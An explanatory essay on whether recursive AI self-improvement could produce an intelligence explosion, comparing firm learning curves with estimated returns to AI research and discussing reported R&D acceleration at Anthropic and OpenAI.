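A doubling of output would be a very large gain, but the extra growth would stop once the doubling was complete. If it took ten years, it would add about 7% a year to output. The growth would stop because Beraja and Talamàs ask what would happen if firms learned the same things faster, not if they learned more. They deliberately leave out AI that does research, which is where an intelligence explosion would have to come from.

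Copying matters more for research because it increases the number of researchers. Patel argues that population size has historically been the main influence on how quickly societies produce new ideas. A company with a capable AI researcher could add thousands more as soon as it had the chips to run them, so computing power would replace the training of human researchers as the limit on research effort. This would happen even if nobody improved the AI's ability to learn.

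### Changing the weights

An AI developer can also change a model's weights by training it further. Much of this resembles staff training, since it leaves the architecture and training algorithm unchanged.

Know-how and the ability to learn are harder to separate in a language model than in a car plant. Training gives a model the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models made better use of such examples. A training run can therefore produce a model that knows more and learns faster from what it reads, and every copy of that model has both advantages. Changes to the architecture or the training algorithm could go further, since they affect how much a model learns from the training run itself.

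These improvements can also accumulate. A firm's next employee has the same kind of brain as the last, but an AI developer that discovers a better training algorithm can use it to build the next model, which may then help find an even better one. This is the strongest reason to think firms' record might not apply to AI.

How much a better learner would gain depends on what else slows the work down. Suppose a discovery takes a human team twelve month-long experiments, run one after another. A learner that learns twice as much from each experiment needs six and finishes in half the time. One that learns twelve times as much needs only one. An even better learner can't finish sooner unless it finds a faster experiment or manages without one.

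### What rewriting costs

Patel's central model would absorb what its copies had learned, but this doesn't happen automatically. Answering questions doesn't normally change a language model's weights. To make the model's experience permanent, a developer has to collect the records, decide which ones are worth learning from, and train the model again. Notes that the model can look up later take fewer resources, but they are more like the plant's whiteboard than a change to the weights.

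Pooling also gets harder once the copies specialise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* pointed out that when the copies no longer have identical weights, a developer can't simply apply one update to all of them. Another commenter doubted that specialised models would have much advantage over general ones. If the second commenter is right, developers can avoid most of the problem by keeping the copies identical.

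Training a model on new material can damage its old skills. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in simple neural networks in 1989. The car plant had a milder version. When it launched the third version of its car, defects on the first version rose by almost 30%, probably because people were busy with the new one. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training data. They can also keep a copy of the earlier model and go back to it, whereas a firm can't keep a copy of an employee who retires.

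The need to check that a new model is better may be the most important drawback of rewriting the learner, because a mistake would affect every copy at once. Suppose the old model fails at 1.1% of tasks and its successor at 1.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, a developer has to test each model on about 160,000 tasks. If both failure rates are a tenth as high, the number rises to about 1.6 million. This is manageable for tasks that take seconds and that a computer can grade, but not for research projects that take weeks.

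Developers can partly avoid this by using harder tests, on which models fail more often, or by looking only for large improvements. Both become more difficult if gains shrink or people can no longer write such tests. Poor evaluation already holds back many of the self-modifying systems that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. An AI that is better at research might also be better at designing tests, but somebody would then have to check those tests.

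### Which limits would remain

The limits on firms have at least three different sources, and rewriting an AI would not affect them all equally.

| Limit on firms | Where it comes from | What a rewritable AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experience disappears when people leave or stop practising | Storage | Removes most of it, though retraining can damage old skills |
| Good methods spread slowly between sites | Transfer | Removes most of it for the model, less for the buildings and people around it |
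| Each new researcher takes about 20 years to train | Transfer | Replaces it with a limit on computing power |
| People learn only so much from each experiment | The human brain | Could raise it, by an unknown amount |
| The easiest discoveries come first | The problems themselves | Leaves it in place |
| Experiments, construction and customers take time | The outside world | Leaves most of it in place, though better planning may help |

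How firms store and transfer know-how explains a good deal about why they differ and why none has pulled far ahead of the rest. An AI company that escaped the limits on storing and transferring know-how could pull ahead in a way that Toyota never could, so the record of firm learning is weak evidence that this won't happen.

Firm learning curves are better evidence about acceleration, because the last two limits in the table would still apply to a perfect learner with a perfect memory. A sceptic who thinks those limits are what stopped firms can accept everything the critics say about brains and still expect no explosion. To disagree, the critics have to show that having better learners, and far more of them, would speed up the search for improvements by more than the growing difficulty slows it, and that waiting between improvements would not take up most of the time.

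## How strongly improvement must feed back before progress accelerates

When an AI system improves itself, it becomes a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea, so the next improvement is harder to find. One equation can describe how these two effects balance:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent r determines how a gain in capability affects the speed of further gains.

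- If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles that speed, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and capability grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and on a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or vertical asymptote.

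Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first takes 12 months.

| Feedback exponent r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9 | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | 20 years |
| −1.1 | 12, 52, 222 | About 660,000 years |

With an r of 1.3, capability reaches a vertical asymptote after about 64 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something will stop the process first, but the equation may still describe a large part of the growth before then. Capability also keeps growing when r is below 1. At 0.8, it rises a thousandfold in 20 years, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

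Since capability has no agreed unit, the value of r depends partly on how we measure capability. If we measured it by the square of A instead of A, an r of 1.3 would become 1.15 and an r of 0.8 would become 0.9, so both would stay on the same side of 1.

### A firm on a fixed budget

The last row of the table describes an aircraft factory. A learning curve doesn't include time, so we need an assumption about how fast the firm produces. The following derivation is illustrative, not an established result about firms.

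Suppose a firm spends the same amount, M, on production every year. Its unit cost is C1 × n^(−b), so the number of units it makes per year is

dn/dt = (M / C1) × n^b

Let productivity A be the number of units the firm gets for a given sum, relative to the first unit, so that A = n^b. Then

dA/dt = b × n^(b − 1) × dn/dt = (b × M / C1) × n^(2b − 1)

Because n is A^(1/b), the right-hand side is a constant times A^(2 − 1/b). The firm's feedback exponent is therefore

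r = 2 − 1/b

On an 80% curve, b is about 0.32 and r is about −1.1. This firm has a feedback loop, since lower costs let it build more aeroplanes and so learn more each year, but the loop is far too weak to keep progress from slowing. For r to reach 1, b must also reach 1, which means every doubling of cumulative output would have to halve the cost. Even the 55% curve, the steepest that Dutton and Thomas found, gives an r of only about 0.84.

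The budget could also grow. If the firm passes its savings on to customers, and a 1% price cut raises unit sales by s%, the same steps give r = 1 + s − 1/b. A fixed budget means s = 1. On an 80% curve, progress speeds up only if s is above about 3.1, and s has to stay that high even after most people who want the product have bought one.

A firm could also put its savings into research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. That saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't finance a rapid second round. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how research can succeed every time without making progress accelerate.

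### Engineers who run on their own chips

None of this involves a better learner. Yudkowsky isolated that difference in a 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, with a thought experiment about the chip maker Intel. He first imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past, or from ten years in the future but sealed so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that neither change would matter much. A new generation of chips might take 17 or 19 months instead of 18, because computing power wasn't the engineers' main constraint. A commenter objected that they couldn't simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy more of the old machines and hardly notice the expense, though he admitted that he didn't know how Intel worked.

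He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. The rest of the economy ran on the same chips, and robots sped up in step. Faster chips now mean faster engineers. Let y be the total time the engineers have spent thinking, by their own clocks, and let R(y) be the chip speed that this much work produces. Then

dy/dt = R(y)

If chip speed doubles with every 18 months of the engineers' subjective time, R is exponential. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the next nine, and the next four and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit within three years. Getting stuck would hardly matter, because if engineers running 1,000 times as fast as people made no progress for ten subjective years, less than four calendar days would pass.

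The result depends on R, however. Suppose instead that chip speed rises only as a power of thinking time, so that R(y) = y^b with b below 1. Then dy/dt = y^b, which is the equation for the firm on a fixed budget, with thinking time in place of cumulative output. Chip speed has the same feedback exponent as the firm's productivity, 2 − 1/b, and does not explode. With b = 0.32, chip speed grows in proportion to t^0.47, compared with t^0.32 for human engineers. Progress still slows down, even though the limits of the human brain no longer apply.

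A rewritten or accelerated learner therefore produces an explosion only if the returns to its work are high enough. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments, saying that feeding a function back into itself "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick". Hanson complained there that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even simple growth models include. One particularly important omission is that the chip industry kept adding researchers, whereas Yudkowsky treated Moore's law as the product of thinking time alone.

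### When the researchers are software

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that separates the number of researchers from the difficulty of their task:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. If β is positive, percentage growth slows, because the feedback exponent with a fixed staff is 1 − β, which is then below 1.

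Ord shows what happens when AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies for a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power. Then L = C × A, and

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, the feedback exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β

Replacing human researchers with AI adds λ to the exponent. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means the extra labour more than offsets the growing difficulty.

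The chip industry shows how much this feedback can matter. Chip density grew steadily by a factor of three million while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so in Jones's equation 18^λ has to equal 3,000,000^β. If λ is 1, β is about 0.19. With a fixed number of human engineers, r would have been about 0.81 and progress would have slowed. If research labour had grown in proportion to chip density, r would have been about 1.81, high enough for progress to accelerate explosively. The second figure is exaggerated, since part of the research budget paid for equipment, which doesn't speed up when the engineers do. But the industry's steady growth is consistent with both results.

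No human organisation has improved explosively, but this is weak evidence about automated research because λ was missing from the exponent for those organisations. Firm records are still useful for estimating β, which would remain after software replaced the researchers.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making itself smarter. But treating efficiency as labour can also overstate progress, since it assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

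*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to short robots that can pick only the low apples. It estimates that in March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running an agent twice produced less than two weeks' worth, because the second run searched among the same easy improvements. If copies of an AI tend to have the same ideas, adding more of them will help less than adding people did, and λ will be lower than the human record suggests.

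### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Most researchers who try to measure these returns report the ratio λ/β, and several of them call it r. It isn't the feedback exponent, although both pass 1 at the same point. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, for example, starts from Jones's equation. To convert the ratio into the feedback exponent, we also need λ or β. If λ is 1, the conversion is

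r = 2 − 1/(λ/β)

This is the firm's formula with λ/β in place of b. The formulas match because both parameters count doublings. On a learning curve, b is the number of times productivity doubles when cumulative output doubles. In research, λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. We can therefore compare an aircraft factory directly with AI research, as long as we remember that the factory learns from building aircraft, while the laboratory learns from doing research.

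The newest estimate, Tadepalli's from October 2026, divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the computing power a model needs to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates of progress in training to get an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

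Other researchers have used longer histories of narrower fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, mainly the recognition of objects in images, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns in vision and language models, measuring research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. The last column below converts the central estimates, assuming λ is 1.

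| Field | Source | λ/β (b for aircraft) | Range | Feedback exponent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft labour | 80% learning curve | 0.32 | – | −1.1 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.8 |
| Language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.2 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.5 |

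The central estimates for AI are all well above the figure for aircraft, and four of the five are above 1. A sceptic therefore can't assume that feedback is as weak in AI research as in a factory. But four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1, so the data don't show whether progress would speed up.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is 1.39. At that value of r, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

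A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. The reason may be that counting authors is a crude way to measure effort. If we keep the same ratio but set λ to 1, r falls to 1.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07, it takes about seven and a half years. Ratios of 1.07 and 1.39 both imply an explosion, but the rest of the world would have much less time to notice it at 1.39.

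Tadepalli also argues that efficiency isn't enough, because research tasks that still need people will eventually hold up the rest. AI must therefore keep learning to do more of them. But if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, it only spreads the same computing power more thinly, so both kinds of progress have to be fast enough. Both were fast enough in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

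### What the estimates leave out

The objection that aircraft learning curves describe a fixed product applies to these estimates too. Researchers measured how much computing power it took to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a given strength at chess or a given score in recognising images or answering science questions. If the objection is a reason to dismiss Wright's 80% curve, it is an equally good reason to be wary of a ratio of 1.2 from image recognition.

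Estimates of returns based on a fixed test could be too low or too high. A fixed test leaves out new abilities, and Chan and colleagues note that most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. Both omissions would make the true returns higher than estimated. But a clearly defined test may be easier to make progress on than AI research as a whole, which would make the true returns lower.

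A more serious problem is that computing power grew very quickly in the years the estimates cover. Some software improvements pay off only on large training runs, so they might have achieved little if computing power had stayed the same. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

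If only that remainder could continue without more computing power, efficiency would grow by about 9% a year. Dividing by the same growth in staff gives a ratio of about 0.1, which is worse than the aircraft factory's 0.32. That is an extreme reading. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large training runs because they expected to have more computing power. With a fixed supply, they might have found other methods. Nobody has observed AI research for long without growing computing power, so we don't know how much those methods would have improved efficiency.

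### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A million automated researchers would have to share the same computing power.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, so that it is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments is fixed, only half of λ enters the exponent, and r becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, r falls from 1.39 to 0.69, which turns an explosion into a slowdown. If labour can't replace experiments at all, extra researchers eventually contribute nothing, and λ disappears from the exponent. Even if software replaced every researcher, r would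 then be 1 − β, the same as for a fixed human staff.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue that an explosion can happen only if labour can substitute well enough for computing power and improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their evidence doesn't settle whether the first condition holds. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't fix this. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they make the largest runs more ambitious by the same factor, so a company can run no more full-scale tests than before.

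Experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better researchers might predict more. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and no forecasting method removes that risk entirely. An AI company can also earn money with its models and buy more chips, much as the firm that cut its prices could sell more aeroplanes. This second feedback loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

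### The time each round takes

Improvement is continuous in the equation, but AI systems improve in rounds. A developer designs a system, trains it, tests it and uses it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes, as well as on k, the average number of new reactions each one triggers. In the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that the reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Similarly, a company's engineers may have a k above 1 and still progress slowly if every round of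 improvement includes building a factory.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that capability can approach a vertical asymptote only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, infinitely many fit into two months. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. Larger gains per round can't make up for this, because a finite number of finite gains never adds up to infinity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the rounds indefinitely. Large training runs can currently take three months or more.

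Suppose that r is 1.3 and the first doubling takes 12 months, as in the first table, but that every doubling requires a full round and no round can take less than three months. The first seven doublings still take 49 months. After that, capability doubles every three months. At month 64, when the smooth equation gives infinity, capability has risen about 4,000-fold and is growing 16-fold a year. Capability now stays finite, but most people would still call this growth an explosion.

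Growth can keep accelerating in percentage terms even if the rounds stay the same length. If capability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it outgrows any exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote. Ord expects a more limited acceleration, in which progress starts at a human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

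An AI agent can already rewrite the software around its model in seconds, whereas a better training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips may take decades. But the fastest rounds of improvement change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too. We can therefore infer little about how fast the whole process could go from how quickly an agent can edit its own code.

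### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

The feedback exponent may also change as research becomes more automated. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that could be used at any time. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as human staff and computing power. This requires the speed of further improvement to rise by more than 1% when the efficiency of AI algorithms rises by 1%. The percentage rise in speed is the feedback exponent at the time of the measurement.

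They rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is again λ/β, which they set to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

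They roughly estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. To get this, they compare Opus 4.8 with a February 2025 model that scored 16 points lower, and assume that AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period. This makes the product of the three factors about 0.6. They think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, so the true average is probably lower.

On this calculation, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but it may have been closer to doing so than the 9% figure suggests. That figure is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest point may have added more than 9%. But the estimate is also too high in one respect, because part of a company's work is waiting for experiments, and making engineers more productive doesn't shorten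 the wait. A company could measure the gain directly by giving some of its teams a new model a few weeks before the others.

Passing the test would not guarantee an explosion. Suppose running a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI is good at improving only one. Efficiency may rise quickly at first, but even if that step becomes free, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of rapid but limited improvement a growth spurt. They also allow that AI may become much better at improving algorithms but little better at anything else, which is close to what Reed expects from an AI confined to a data centre.

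Failing the test doesn't rule out an explosion, because the exponent can rise when AI takes over the tasks that kept it low. Ord points out more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a vertical asymptote, because whether there is one depends on the whole future path. An exponent of 1.2 this year would be evidence that progress is speeding up now, but to predict how long that will last, a forecaster also needs to know how many improvements are left, how short the rounds can get, and which inputs will run out first.

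## AI companies as firms whose learner is being rewritten

Like other firms, AI companies have staff, budgets and suppliers, and they wait for chips and test results much as an aircraft maker waits for metal and flight tests. Their researchers have the same kind of brain as Toyota's employees. But each year their product does a larger share of the research that leads to its successor, and they can change its architecture and training algorithm with each generation.

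This makes AI companies the most informative cases available, because they fall between the firms in the historical record and the machine Good imagined. They at least partly meet the first half of H2's condition, improving the base learner. Researchers can now try to measure whether the returns are high enough to meet the second half.

The base learner may have changed less than the steady run of new models suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Better recipes, which include the architecture and the training algorithm, cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, only about a third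 of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from changing the learner, and the rest came from giving it better material, as firms do when they improve their training courses. But these experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so they would miss any recipe that helps only at large scale.

### What each view predicts

Suppose an AI company kept its staff and computing power constant for several years. Each doubling of its software's efficiency would take longer than the last if the company resembled other firms, but less time if feedback were strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

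No leading company has run this experiment, since they all keep hiring people and buying chips. Long-run averages don't help much either. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. This means efficiency doubled about every nine months on average, but it doesn't show whether the later doublings came faster than the earlier ones.

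The predictions therefore need adjusting for companies whose inputs are growing. When inputs grow steadily, an ordinary firm should also progress steadily, as the chip industry did. Under strong feedback, progress should speed up even if inputs grow no faster than before.

A useful new tool can produce a speed-up in any firm. Suppose that λ and β both equal 1 in Jones's equation, and that research labour and efficiency have each been doubling every year. A new tool then triples the work each researcher can do, but only once. Progress in the first year is twice as fast as before. The speed-up shrinks to 1.3 times in the second year and 1.1 times in the third, because the extra work uses up the easier ideas sooner. Under strong feedback, the second year would be faster than the first, so a single year of doubled speed is consistent with either a one-time gain or strong feedback.

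### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually detailed outside study of an AI company's progress. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

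METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks real-world ability.

The main published evidence is that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

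METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help and reached twice the old rate with it. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But compute was still growing, and staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing too. A test of self-sustaining acceleration would have to hold both constant.

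Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's details about bottlenecks and its estimates of algorithmic progress, which would bear directly on the feedback exponent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would count against the sceptic if outsiders could see the reasoning behind it. METR says that even with full access to the redacted evidence, it found several plausible interpretations of much of it.

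### Other explanations for the same data

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up was a delayed version of one OpenAI had already had. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If AI help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not.

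Data from Epoch AI give this some support. Three of four measures of capability showed progress speeding up. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

METR's account is fairly close to this. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI only for the present. OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 continued in a roughly straight line, which suggests that a good new training method can sustain faster progress for some time. A lasting speed-up may therefore not need another cause. The index alone can't settle what caused the speed-up, though the redacted evidence may.

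The shape of the index data is also uncertain. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that they fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies to the stronger claim that there was a jump but no change in speed. He says that data from the public models alone are consistent with this, but data from the unreleased models are not, and that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump followed by a more modest acceleration remains possible.

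According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2, but this announcement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

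On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is partly a forecast. METR's confidence interval is also too wide to distinguish a measurement of 1.97 from 2.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

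Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute kept growing at its old pace, software progress must have sped up by somewhat more than capability progress did. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of two to three.

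If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour gets the boost, that boost must be the square of two to three, or about four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to around ten.

If this is right, Anthropic had about ten times the research labour it would have had without AI and got about twice the progress, so each step forward took roughly five times as much labour. This is the pattern Bloom and colleagues found in chips and medicines, compressed into about a year. This pattern doesn't rule out an explosion, because an AI company may be able to increase its research labour tenfold again. But on the same assumptions, that would only double its speed once more.

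As direct evidence, Cotra points to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. That is close to a tenfold boost, but METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report gave several reasons to distrust this kind of survey, including a small sample and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI speeds them up.

Code is easier to count, and Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much of it per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much this increased research output. In every model Kwa (2026) considered, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

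Code per engineer measures output, much as aeroplanes per worker does. A company could write eight times as much code without any person or model learning more from an experiment. The extra code may contribute to progress by letting researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. It may also include features and tests that nobody would have bothered to write when engineers' time was scarce.

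### OpenAI's falling loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, where loss measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. According to a digest of Pachocki's post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.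 That improvement would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, compared with about one year at the later rate.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

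The period before 2026 therefore looks slower on this measure than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more capable. When a company neglects one route to improvement and then returns to it, progress along that route will seem to accelerate dramatically. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

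In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an explanation for the sudden drop that doesn't require much help from AI. On this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, and the company had plenty of unused computing power to apply it to. gw treats this as the default explanation unless someone finds a better one, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

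Pachocki's own forecast fits it reasonably well. He thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, so he presumably doesn't think AI has already caused one in pretraining.

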